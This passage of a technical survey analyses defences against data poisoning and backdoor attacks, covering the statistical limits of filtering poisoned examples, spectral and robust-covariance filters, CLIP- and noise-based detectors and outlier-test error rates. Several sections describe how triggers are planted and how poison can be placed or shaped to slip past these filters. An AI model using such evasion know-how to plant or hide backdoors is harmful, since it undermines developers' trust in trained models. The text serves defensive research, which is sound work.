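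For two Gaussians with variance one in every direction and means a distance s apart, the smallest possible sum is 2(1 − Φ(s/2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. The cut-off for the best test is midway between the means. The table applies that cut-off to a class with 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned examples.

| Distance between the means | Smallest possible sum | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples deleted |
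|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 77 | 1,466 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 40 | 754 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 17 | 317 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2 | 29 |

A developer can move the cut-off to keep more clean data, but then more poison stays too. At distance 3, a cut-off that deletes only 1% of the clean examples misses a quarter of the poison, or about 63 examples.

These figures are for a developer who knows both distributions exactly, which no real developer does. If the examples are drawn independently, a larger data set doesn't lower the limit, because the other examples add nothing to what the developer already knows about P and Q.

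Detecting that a data set contains poison is much easier than identifying the poisoned examples. At distance 1, the poison shifts the mean by 0.05 along the line between the two means. With 5,000 examples, the sampling error along that line is about 0.014. A developer who knew the clean mean and the direction would see a shift of three and a half standard errors and could be fairly sure that the data set was poisoned, but still could not sort individual examples into clean and poisoned with a combined error below 0.62. Pichler and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of deciding whether a data set is poisoned. That bound weakens in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, while the limit on sorting individual examples doesn't depend on that number.

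### Consequential for the mean, consequential for a classifier

Diakonikolas and Kane discuss the random-direction example and reply that an estimator needs to remove only the "consequential outliers", those that can move the estimate appreciably. Poisoned points scattered in random directions can stay because their effects cancel out.

An accurate estimate is enough for someone who wants the mean, but not for a developer who wants a trustworthy classifier, because an example that barely affects the mean can greatly affect the classifier.

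In this example, a linear classifier labels traffic signs as "stop" or "speed limit" using two features. The *shape* feature is −1 for stop signs and +1 for speed-limit signs, and the *sticker* feature is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and outputs "speed limit" when the total is positive. The clean training signs have no stickers. The adversary adds one stop sign with a sticker and labels it "speed limit".

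Any such classifier that fits the whole training set must give a positive total to a stop sign with a sticker. It therefore misreads every such sign, so the attack success rate is 100%. Yet the one poisoned example moves the mean of the 5,000 examples labelled "speed limit" by less than 0.001.

One poisoned example may not be enough in a real network, which has many more features and might memorise one odd photograph without learning anything general about stickers. The toy case does show why an example's influence on a mean differs from its influence on a classifier. One example among 5,000 has a weight of one five-thousandth in a mean, but no clean example has a sticker, so the rest of the data doesn't counteract the poisoned example's effect on how the classifier treats stickers.

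Points that distort the estimate can also be harmless to the classifier. Suppose someone adds 250 correctly labelled speed-limit signs, photographed in such strong glare that they lie ten standard deviations from the others in brightness. They shift the class mean by 0.5, so a filter should remove them before estimating the mean. But they don't mislead the classifier, and might even help it read signs in bright sunlight.

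### Outliers by position and outliers by origin

Statisticians have long disagreed about what an outlier is, and their two definitions correspond to the two tasks. Dong and colleagues define an outlier as a point that comes from a different process, so a poisoned example is an outlier wherever it lies. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) instead defines outliers by their position relative to the model for the good observations. The task is then to find the observations in an *outlier region*, which has very little probability under that model.

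The size of the outlier region depends on the sample size. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, choose the region so that a clean sample has only a small chance, such as 5%, of containing any point in it. For 5,000 points from a one-dimensional Gaussian, the region begins about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. A method that removed exactly the outliers, in Davies and Gather's sense, would therefore delete a clean point at 4.5 standard deviations and keep 250 poisoned points at 3.4.

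Outliers can also interfere with their own detection. *Masking* occurs when outliers cause a test to miss outliers, and *swamping* when they cause it to flag ordinary points. Davies and Gather measure a method's resistance to each by a *breakdown point*:

- The **masking breakdown point** is the smallest share of outliers that can make the method miss an outlier that is arbitrarily far away.
- The **swamping breakdown point** is the smallest share of outliers that can make the method treat an ordinary observation as an arbitrarily extreme outlier.

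Suppose a test on 100 component lifetimes flags any lifetime more than eight times the mean. If 13 of the lifetimes are enormous and equal, they raise the mean so much that each is only about 7.7 times the mean, and the test misses all 13, however large they are. Comparing lifetimes with the median avoids this, because the median stays moderate until about half of the data is bad. Schultze and Pawlitschko prove that their stepwise test based on the median has a masking breakdown point of essentially one half. For the version based on the mean, that point tends to zero as the sample grows.

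Robust estimation and detection are linked. Davies and Gather found that methods based on robust statistics reach the highest possible breakdown points. So do outward tests, which start from the central observations and work towards the extremes, but the robust methods do better in the worst case. *The masking breakdown point of multivariate outlier identification rules* (Becker and Gather, 1997) extended the framework to multivariate data and studied how the breakdown point of the underlying estimates affects masking.

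A breakdown point concerns only outliers that are arbitrarily far away. A method with the highest possible breakdown point, one half, can still miss any amount of poison at a moderate distance. Schultze and Pawlitschko therefore also calculate the *largest nonidentifiable outlier*, which is how far out a point can lie and still go undetected when a given number of other outliers are present. This measure is closer to what a developer needs, but it doesn't cover poison that lies among the clean points.

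Robust estimates don't guarantee few false alarms either. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli cite a warning from 1990 that one well-known robust procedure may find "outliers everywhere". They take this to mean that a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% or 5% may have a much higher actual rate.

### Triggers and natural features

All these examples specify a clean distribution, usually a Gaussian. No one has a comparable description of photographs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a filter has no basis for treating a trigger differently from natural features.

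In one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attacker pastes computer-generated hats on some of the cats. The labels remain correct and the pictures are fairly plausible, but adding a hat to another photograph then pushes the trained model towards "cat". ImageNet also contains triggers that no one planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". Removing poisoned data cannot fix such a weakness, nor can it remove a backdoor that an attacker plants in a network without poisoning any data.

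Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not, and that each assumption has its own way of failing:

- Some defences, including those of Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues, assume that clean and poisoned examples separate in the network's representations. An adversary who knows this can design an attack that avoids the separation.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular form, which a hat does not.
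- Another assumes that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks that use correct labels can violate this.
- Some certified defences assume that the features needed for good accuracy each appear in more examples than the adversary can poison. In real data, many useful features are rare.

They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to delete the planted feature rather than the natural one.

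Under this assumption, they prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem, provided that a simple linear formula predicts the effect of training on different subsets accurately enough. The guarantee covers which examples are poisoned, not only an estimate. But solving the problem exactly is too slow, so in practice they use an approximate search.

The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 models trained for each. In one test, with 5% poison, the assumption failed at first because random halves of the data already contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on 30% subsets instead of halves fixed this.

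They deleted the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in that test) and retrained the models, which then classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11–76% without a defence. With their version of Tran and colleagues' filter, the models classified less than a third of triggered images correctly in three of the eight tests.

Later work has tried to distinguish natural features from backdoors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that analyse computer code, attributes the problem to a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, not to the feature itself. On this view, a legitimate feature can behave like a backdoor if biased training data makes the model rely on it too heavily. The paper concedes that the boundary is not always clear in practice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting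 backdoors, warns that a detector may flag a clean model with natural weaknesses of this kind as backdoored. Pichler and colleagues observe that the reported results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so few evaluations would expose such false alarms.

Pichler and colleagues also turn the general argument into a theorem about a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly but not the attack, and must decide whether the training data is poisoned. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples must be at least 0.999.

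Suppose, for example, that clean examples are equally likely to be any of an enormous number of images, and the adversary draws poison from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Someone who knew the secret set could recognise almost every poisoned image, but to anyone else each one looks clean. The only clue is that images from the smaller set start to repeat sooner, and repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the set's size. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the theorem requires at least 10^3697 training examples to reduce the error to 10%.

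The theorem concerns the worst case over both clean distributions and attacks, and real photographs are very different from a uniform draw from all possible images. It therefore doesn't rule out filters that work on particular data against particular attacks, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. And if a detector can learn to recognise unusual data under the allowed distributions, then with enough clean samples it can do almost as well as one that knows both the clean distribution and the attack. A guarantee about the remaining poison therefore needs a restriction on the data or the adversary, such as a minimum separation between the clean and poisoned means.

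## Proofs that bound how much poison remains

Tran and colleagues give such a guarantee for their backdoor filter, which deletes the examples with the largest squared projections on the direction of largest variance. They prove that if the clean and poisoned means are far enough apart, most of the poisoned examples have larger squared projections than most of the clean ones. Later theorems need less separation, but they assume more about the shape of the data, or assume outright that the scores of clean and poisoned examples differ.

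### Spectral separability

Let D be the distribution of clean examples and W that of poisoned ones. The developer samples from the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, which has mean μ and varies most along the direction v. Tran and colleagues call D and W *ε-spectrally separable* if some threshold t satisfies two conditions:

- less than an ε share of the clean examples have |v·(x − μ)| above t;
- less than an ε share of the poisoned examples have |v·(x − μ)| below t.

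In a class with 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned examples, ε is 5%. If the sample matches these shares, a filter that deleted everything beyond t would leave less than 5% of the poison, or at most 12 examples. It might also delete up to 237 clean examples.

The filter is not given t, however. It deletes a fixed number of examples, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and the definition guarantees less for that rule. Up to 237 clean examples may lie beyond t, and the definition allows them all to score higher than every poisoned example. If they do, deleting 375 examples removes only 138 poisoned ones and leaves 112.

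With a quota of 250, the definition guarantees removing only 13 poisoned examples, although Tran and colleagues write that deleting the top ε share is "essentially guaranteed" to remove them all. A quota of 500 would leave at most 12 poisoned examples, but it would also remove at least 250 clean ones. These worst cases arise only when the clean data is heavy-tailed. If few clean examples lie beyond t, the smaller quotas work almost as well.

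### How far apart the means must be

Tran and colleagues prove that D and W are ε-spectrally separable if neither has variance above σ² in any direction and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires the means to be at least √(6/ε)σ apart, which is about 11σ at ε = 5% and more than 24σ at ε = 1%. Rarer poison has to lie further away because it adds less to the variance.

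The proof has three steps, in which Δ is the vector between the two means:

1. The gap between the means contributes ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. Since v is the direction of largest variance, the variance along v must be at least that large.
2. The spread within the two groups accounts for at most σ² of the variance along v. The rest must come from the gap between the means, so v points largely along Δ.
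3. The projections of the two groups on v therefore have well-separated means, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how many examples stray far from their own group's mean.

With σ = 1 and ε = 5%, the means are 10.95 apart, and the second step shows that at least 9.95 of this distance remains after projection on v. The overall mean lies a twentieth of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one, so the clean projections are centred 0.50 to one side of it and the poisoned ones 9.45 to the other. If t is 4.97, a clean example must lie at least 4.47 from its group's mean to cross the threshold, and a poisoned one at least 4.48 from its group's mean to fall short of it. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/4.47², or 5%, of the clean examples and just under 5% of the poisoned ones can lie that far away.

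These figures come from the steps of the proof. The constants printed in the paper are not quite consistent. One intermediate lemma states that the squared projection of Δ on v is at least 2σ²/ε. Using that value in the other intermediate lemma allows a miss rate of 5.8ε, which is 29% at ε = 5%, or 72 of the 250 poisoned examples. But the proof in the supplement proves a stronger lower bound of 4σ²/ε, which gives the intended miss rate of ε.

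A second error has the opposite effect. The overall mean lies between the two groups, so the distance available for telling them apart is only (1 − 2ε) times the projected gap. The proof omits this factor, and restoring it raises the miss rate to about 1.6ε at ε = 5%. Undoing a rounding step in the other proof then brings the rate back to just under ε, as in the calculation above. The corrected argument supports the lemma up to about 5% contamination. At 10%, it gives a miss rate of 1.7ε, and the constant would have to rise from 6 to about 7.4 for the lemma to hold. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and the repair does not change how the required distance depends on ε.

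The lemma applies to whole distributions. For a finite sample, the supplement raises the required squared distance to 10σ²/ε, which at ε = 5% means a distance of about 14 standard deviations. The finite-sample version also assumes that no example lies too far from its group's mean, and it requires a sample size of order d log n/ε. Ignoring constant factors, 5,000 examples at ε = 5% would be enough for at most 29 dimensions.

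Tran and colleagues published statistics for two of their attacks that allow a rough check of whether real representations meet the condition. If each class held 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, as in their plots, the clean and poisoned means were about 4.0 standard deviations apart in one attack and 5.6 in the other, using the clean data's standard deviation in the direction where it varies most. The lemma requires 8.1 at that level of contamination. The filter still removed nearly all the poison in tests of this kind, so the condition is stricter than necessary, and the lemma does not explain why the filter worked.

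### Poison in a narrow direction

The lemma measures separation against the largest variance in any direction. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the poison may stand out only in a direction with little variance.

Suppose the clean data has standard deviation 1 in every direction except u, where it has 0.1, and all 250 poisoned examples lie at distance 1 from the clean mean along u, which is ten standard deviations in that direction. The total variance along u is still only 0.06, compared with 0.95 in every other direction, so the filter projects the data onto some direction other than u. In that projection, all the poison lies at the centre and gets the lowest scores. The filter deletes 375 clean examples and no poison, which raises the poisoned share from 5% to 5.4%.

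*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) uses a construction of this kind to show that robust whitening is necessary. Whitening by the true clean covariance stretches u tenfold, which puts the poison at distance 10 and makes u the direction of largest variance. Whitening by the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data instead sets that data's variance to exactly one in every direction, so the filter would find u only by luck.

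Hayase and colleagues saw the same problem in their image experiments, where the poison often lay in low-variance directions. Their SPECTRE filter uses robust whitening for this reason. The theorem in their paper covers only the estimation step. If the clean data are Gaussian and the sample size is of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the relative error of the estimated covariance is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), with probability at least 9/10.

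### From covariance error to score error

Let η be the relative error of the estimated covariance, meaning that the estimated variance in every direction is between 1 − η and 1 + η times the true clean variance. After whitening with this estimate, an example's squared distance from the mean is between 1/(1 + η) and 1/(1 − η) times what perfect whitening would give. A squared projection on one direction changes by a factor in the same range, and the direction itself tilts slightly.

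At ε = 5%, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15. If the unspecified constant were one, the whitened clean data would have a variance between 0.87 and 1.18 in every direction. Poison at a true separation of 10 would appear between 9.3 and 10.8 standard deviations away, and poison at a separation of 1 would appear between 0.93 and 1.08. An accurate covariance thus preserves existing separation but cannot create it.

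The error in the estimated covariance also limits how small a separation the filter can detect. Poison at separation s adds ε(1 − ε)s² to the variance along its direction, while the estimation error can add about ε log(1/ε) along a direction that contains no poison. The two are equal when s is roughly √log(1/ε), which is about 1.8 standard deviations at ε = 5%, again taking the constant as one. Closer poison may add less variance than the estimation error, and the filter may select the wrong direction.

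Even with the right direction, a bound on the remaining poison needs an assumption about both the clean data and the poison, because covariance gives little information about tails. If the clean data has heavy tails, clean examples can fill the filter's quota, and if the poison has heavy tails, some of it lies close to the clean mean.

### A bound for Gaussian representations

In their 2023 journal paper *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*, Wang and colleagues make such assumptions and prove a removal guarantee for a version of SPECTRE. They study *federated learning*, in which many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without sharing their data. In their defence, each client sends a server its average representation for the target class, and the server filters clients instead of images. The mathematics is the same for images, and they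 present the theorem as the first theoretical justification of filters based on robust covariance estimation in either setting.

The theorem assumes the following:

- Clean and poisoned representations are independent draws from two Gaussians in d dimensions, mixed in the proportions 1 − ε and ε.
- After whitening by the true clean covariance, the poison has variance at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is less than one. The poison is thus less spread out than the clean data.
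- The contamination ε is below some constant, and the sample size n is at least of order d²/ε³, up to logarithmic factors.

Choose any positive whole number m. There are constants c and c′, depending only on m, such that if the whitened distance between the means is at least

c√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then with probability at least 9/10 the poisoned share of what remains after filtering is at most c′εᵐ.

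The proof first shows that the direction of largest variance in the whitened data is close to the direction of the poison. The squared sine of the angle between them is at most a constant times (log(1/ε) + ξ)²/s⁴, where s is the separation, so doubling the separation cuts this bound by a factor of 16. The second half uses the Gaussian tails to bound how much poison survives the filter. The filter's cut-off lies at most a constant times √log(1/ε) from the clean mean, because few clean points fall beyond that distance. A poisoned example survives only if it falls short of the cut-off, which becomes very unlikely once the poisoned mean is well past it.

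The difference from Tran and colleagues' lemma is largest when poison is rare. This table gives the required separation in standard deviations for ξ close to one.

| Contamination | Tran and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, before the constant c |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 2.8 |

The older lemma requires the poison to add more variance than the clean data's spread could, and that spread stays the same as ε falls. After robust whitening, the added variance only has to exceed the estimation error, which shrinks almost as fast as ε.

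The next table shows how quickly Gaussian tails cut the remaining poison, assuming the filter whitens perfectly and is given the right direction. There are 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned examples, with the poison half as spread out as the clean data. The filter deletes the 375 examples furthest from the clean mean.

| Separation | Expected number of poisoned examples left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 116 |
| 2.5 | 51 |
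| 3 | 13 |
| 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

The theorem gives no such numbers because Wang and colleagues leave c and c′ unspecified. With ε = 5% and m = 3, εᵐ is 0.0125%, or less than one image in a filtered class. But if c′ were 400, the bound would be 5%, no better than the initial contamination. The result describes how the remaining share scales as ε falls, but a developer cannot use it to calculate how many poisoned points remain in a particular data set.

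#### The sample it needs

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the filter first reduces the representations to 32 dimensions. At ε = 5%, d²/ε³ is then about 8.2 million, compared with the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. Even in one dimension, it would be 8,000. The theorem's n is the number of clients in a training round, which is 50 in their experiments.

Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that they face the same difficulty with the estimation theorem, which needs on the order of d²/ε² examples. Their representations have 4,096 dimensions, so at ε = 5% the theorem requires about 6.7 billion examples. Even with the representations reduced to 32 dimensions, it would require about 410,000. The reduction may also discard the direction that separates the poison. In one of their tests, 60 dimensions were too many for the covariance estimate, while another test needed at least 85 to catch the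 poison. They choose the number of dimensions for each data set with a heuristic that has no guarantee.

These requirements are probably much stricter than necessary. In a clean Gaussian sample of 4,750 points in 32 dimensions, the largest variance in any direction is about 1.17, compared with a true variance of 1. Poison at separation 4 adds 0.76 at ε = 5%, so it would stand out clearly. The filter may still work on data sets too small for the theorem, but experiments would have to show that it does.

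#### What the theorem leaves out

Wang and colleagues analyze what they describe as a simplified setting, where each example's score is its squared projection on a single direction. In practice, SPECTRE combines many directions in its score, because Hayase and colleagues found that the single-direction score can fail. The proof also doesn't account for the initial reduction to fewer dimensions.

The theorem relies on assumptions about the poison that an adversary has no reason to respect. For example, it does not cover poison split into 50 small groups along perpendicular axes. Such poison is not Gaussian, and with five examples per group at 23 standard deviations, its variance along each axis is about 10, above the limit of one.

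The bound covers a single filtering step, but in federated training the server filters repeatedly, and Wang and colleagues observed that the small amount of poison left after each step adds up. With 3% of clients malicious and 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten characters, the attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, including SPECTRE. Their own defence therefore also stops training early, and a separate corollary covers early stopping.

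### Clusters with separated centres

Some defences split each class into two clusters instead of scoring examples. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) states a purification guarantee for this approach in models that learn a series of tasks. If the poison shifts the centre of its group far enough, the two clusters correspond to the clean and poisoned populations with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a chosen failure probability.

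The supporting lemma bounds the error of each estimated centre by σ√(2 log(2/ρ)/m) for a group of m examples with spread σ. For 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned examples, with ρ = 5%, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.17 standard deviations. The paper calls the separation reliable when the shift exceeds "the estimation uncertainty of feature prototypes", meaning these errors.

That comparison is not enough to sort individual examples. Two Gaussian groups whose means are one standard deviation apart would pass it easily, yet they overlap so much that no test can sort them well, however large the sample. The lemma's proof also assumes part of what it is meant to show, because it averages over the true clean and poisoned groups, while a clustering algorithm can average only over the groups it has found.

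### Assuming that the scores separate

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, put the separation assumption on the scores themselves. Their defence uses CLIP, a publicly available model that matches images with text, as a second opinion on the labels. It flags two kinds of example:

- **Probable false labels.** CLIP gives the example's label a very low probability, as it might for a stop sign labelled "speed limit".
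- **Suspiciously easy examples.** The developer's own model, after five passes through the data, gives the label a very high probability. This is meant to catch correctly labelled images with a trigger, because the trigger makes the label easy to predict.

The theorem assumes that, on the underlying distributions, the first rule misses at most a share a of the falsely labelled poison, the second misses at most a share b of the correctly labelled poison, and the two rules flag at most shares f and g of the clean data. In a sample with n falsely labelled poisoned examples, the probability that the first rule misses more than a share a + r of them is then at most exp(−2nr²), for any margin r. Bounds of the same form hold for the probability that the second rule misses more than b + r of the correctly labelled poison, and that the two rules together flag more than f + g + r of the clean data.

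Suppose a is 5% and there are 250 falsely labelled examples. With a margin of ten percentage points, at most 37 of them remain, with a failure probability of 0.7%. A margin of five points lowers the limit to 25 but raises the failure probability to 29%.

Unlike the theorem of Wang and colleagues, this one has explicit constants, does not assume Gaussian data and does not require the developer to know ε. It has these advantages because it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that the rules catch 95% of the poison from a given attack, which is the hard part to establish. It proves only that a sample will not differ much from the population.

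Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good calibration of the models, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right, does not imply separated scores, and that the defender does not know the four rates. A defender could estimate these rates from an independently labelled set of examples, but only for the attacks in that set. The theorem also requires the scoring models to be fixed independently of the examples they score. In the experiments, the developer's model trains on the same data it scores, so the theorem does not cover the defence as they ran it. The theorem also does not guarantee the final attack success rate or the accuracy on clean data.

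Xu and colleagues also tested an adversary who knows the defence and makes the trigger fainter or randomly masks parts of it. Many of the poisoned examples then fell outside the flagged region, which is how one would expect the assumption to fail. The attack success rate still stayed below 2.4%, which they attribute to the weakness of the triggers in the unflagged examples.

### Assuming a minimum trigger size

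A backdoor trigger that is strong enough to work may also be detectable. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on the idea that a backdoored model keeps its prediction for a triggered image when random noise is added, while its predictions for clean images shift. The detector adds Gaussian noise to each training image three times and averages the largest change in any class probability. It flags an image as poisoned if this average is at or below a threshold, which is chosen so that about 5% of a small set of known clean images fall below it.

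Their main theorem concerns the length of the trigger, measured as the straight-line distance between the image with and without it. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise and define three further quantities:

- p is the probability that the model gives the target class for the triggered image;
- q is an upper limit on the probability that the untriggered image, with noise, lands in the target class;
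- ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score, for which they use the detection threshold in practice.

The theorem states that the detector is guaranteed to catch the image if the trigger's length is at least

τ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. It also assumes that noise always lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image. In their tests on CIFAR-10, at least 99.6% of poisoned images satisfied this.

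The proof instead shows that an image with a trigger below the stated length escapes detection. A short trigger can raise the target-class probability of a noisy image only by a limited amount, so the prediction must change when noise is added, and the score must be high. This gives a lower bound on the score, whereas the detector flags low scores. For a longer trigger the lower bound becomes weak, so the score can be low but doesn't have to be.

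With τ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.10 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives a length of 1.26. If the trigger has length 1, the noisy image has a target-class probability of at most 0.39. Its score is then at least 0.60, so the detector misses it. If the trigger has length 3, the score is only guaranteed to be at least 0.03, so the theorem does not determine whether it falls below the threshold. Proving that a given trigger size is sufficient for detection would require an upper bound on the score, and therefore an assumption that the model's prediction for triggered images is stable under noise.

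The detector works well in many of the experiments, but trigger length alone does not determine how well. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 90.4% and 99.9% of images with triggers of length 0.8 or more. With shorter triggers, it caught 99.7% of the images when the classes were equally large, but only 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

Lin and colleagues do not claim security against every adaptive attack. They exclude backdoors with several triggers or target classes, and they assume the adversary cannot tamper with the clean reference images or the training procedure.

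Their second guarantee concerns false alarms and is better supported. If a clean training image is statistically interchangeable with the n reference images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. At a 5% setting, the false-alarm probability is then at most 5% + 1/(n + 1), averaged over possible reference sets. With 100 reference images, the limit is about 6%. The bound holds for any model and any distribution of images, but it gives no information about the poison.

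The false-alarm rates in the CIFAR-10 experiments ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, and random variation in the choice of 100 reference images cannot explain the highest rates. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the reference images. Networks are often more confident about images they trained on, which would make predictions for those images more stable under noise and give clean training images suspiciously low scores.

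## Guarantees about discarded clean data

The false-alarm bound of Lin and colleagues, the counting argument for randomised filters, and the fixed deletion quota in the filter of Tran and colleagues all limit how many clean examples a filter deletes. The last two do not need clean reference images. None of the three limits which clean examples the filter deletes, so a filter can stay within any of these limits and still delete most of a small group.

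### The counting bound

At ε = 5%, the counting argument shows that, with probability at least 2/3, at most 30% of the clean set is lost. For a clean set of 5,000 images, that is at most 1,500, including the 250 that the adversary replaced. If the adversary only adds images, the limit is 15%, or 750 images.

Suppose that 5% of the clean images in the "speed limit" class show signs at night. The filter could delete all of them without violating the bound, and the estimated mean would hardly change. If the clean data has variance at most one in every direction, deleting a share p of it moves the mean by at most √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.23 standard deviations at p = 5%. The mean moves that far only if the night-time images are all at a single point 4.4 standard deviations from the clean mean. If they are centred two standard deviations away, deleting them all moves the mean by about 0.1 standard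 deviations.

The filter might well pick out a small group of clean points, such as night-time images. Like poisoned points, these images can raise the variance by lying off to one side of the rest of the data.

When there are 250 poisoned images, Pittas and Pensia's sharper theorem limits the number of discarded clean images to 83 with probability 2/3. Most of a group of 250 clean images would then be kept, but a group of 80 could still be discarded entirely.

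### A fixed quota

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, and a filter deletes the 375 highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the number of poisoned ones. At best, it deletes all 250 poisoned images and 125 clean ones. At worst, it deletes 375 clean images, which raises the poisoned share from 4.8% to 5.1%. Deleting 375 images at random would remove about 18 poisoned ones and leave the share unchanged, so a filter that removes fewer than 18 raises the share.

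In this example, the number of clean images deleted always equals the number of poisoned images that remain plus 125. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, so with a quota of 375, the filter must have deleted 182 clean images from that class.

A quota guarantees a limit on how many clean points the filter discards, whatever the data looks like. But the filter deletes its full quota even when there is no poison. Tran and colleagues apply the same quota to every class, which in CIFAR-10 removes 7.5% of the images in each of the nine untargeted classes. If the classes had different sizes, a quota of 375 images would remove three quarters of a class of 500 and all of a class of 300.

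The amount of clean data lost also depends on the developer's guess of how many images are poisoned. Someone who allows for 500 poisoned images when there are 250 will delete 750 images from the class, at least 500 of them clean. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* calls the choice of how many examples to remove "a challenging question". Its main experiment removed 10% of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, although removing 1% was enough to counter one simple trigger and 5% was enough for several kinds of trigger.

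### Robust distances and false alarms

A statistical test deletes only the points that look too extreme to be clean, so the number of deletions depends on the data. The classical test starts from a robust estimate of the mean and covariance, uses it to whiten the data, and measures each point's squared distance from the mean. If the clean data is Gaussian, the clean points' squared distances approximately follow a chi-squared distribution. The test can then assign each point a *p-value*, the probability that a clean point would lie at least as far from the mean.

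A common rule flags every point with a p-value below 2.5%. In *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011) warn that users of this rule must expect false outliers in most data sets of realistic size. With 100 clean points, the chance of at least one false flag is about 92%. In a class of 5,000 clean images, the rule would flag about 125.

*Simultaneous* error control limits the chance of flagging even one clean point in the whole data set. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides this limit by the number of points. With 5,000 points and a 1% limit, it flags only points with p-values below 0.0002%.

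This requires accurate p-values in the far tail, where the chi-squared approximation is often poor. In *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009) ran several tests on 10,000 simulated Gaussian data sets without outliers. Each test should have raised a false alarm in 1% of them. One test used the minimum covariance determinant, a popular robust estimator that fits the mean and covariance to the most tightly packed half of the data. With 100 points in ten dimensions, it raised a false alarm in 89% of the data sets. With 1,000 points, the rate was still 4.7%. A false alarm means that the test flagged at least one clean point, so these rates do not give the share of clean points lost.

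Riani and colleagues' own method, the *forward search*, had rates between 1.0% and 1.5%. It starts from a small, robustly chosen subset and repeatedly refits the mean and covariance as the subset grows to include the nearest points. At each step it measures the distance to the nearest point outside the subset. An unusually large distance suggests that only outliers are left. The subset contains the most central points, which makes the data look less spread out than it is, and the cut-offs allow for this.

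Strict control of false flags also means missing more outliers. Cerioli and Farcomeni, in *Error rates for multivariate outlier detection*, propose controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of clean points among those flagged. They refine the robust estimate, calculate more accurate p-values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
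2. Find the last one, at rank i, that is no larger than iα/n, where α is the permitted false discovery rate.
3. Flag that point and every point with a smaller p-value.

The cut-off loosens as the number of extreme points grows. With 5,250 images and α = 5%, the cut-off is 0.24% if the procedure flags 250 images and 0.001% if it flags one.

Cerioli and Farcomeni tested the rules on 2,000 points in 50 dimensions, with outliers about 8.5 standard deviations from the clean mean. When 10% of the points were outliers, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% wrongly flagged 8.4 clean points on average, and simultaneous control flagged 0.07. A third rule, which tests each point separately at 5% once it has found evidence of any outlier, flagged 83 clean points.

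The table compares the limits for a class with 5,000 clean images and 250 added poisoned ones. The last three rows assume that the p-values are accurate.

| Rule | Clean images deleted | Clean images deleted if there is no poison |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised filter | at most 750, with probability 2/3 | none, if the clean variance is below the stopping threshold |
| Quota of 375 | 125 to 375 | 375 |
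| Separate tests at 2.5% | about 125 | about 125 |
| Simultaneous control at 1% | none in 99% of data sets | none in 99% of data sets |
| False discovery control at 5% | about 13 on average, if the test flags all the poison | none in 95% of data sets |

False discovery control limits only the average share of clean points among those flagged, so the share in any one data set can exceed the limit. Cerioli and Farcomeni also study a stricter rule that limits the chance of this share exceeding 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives bounds on the actual share for tests that do not assume Gaussian data.

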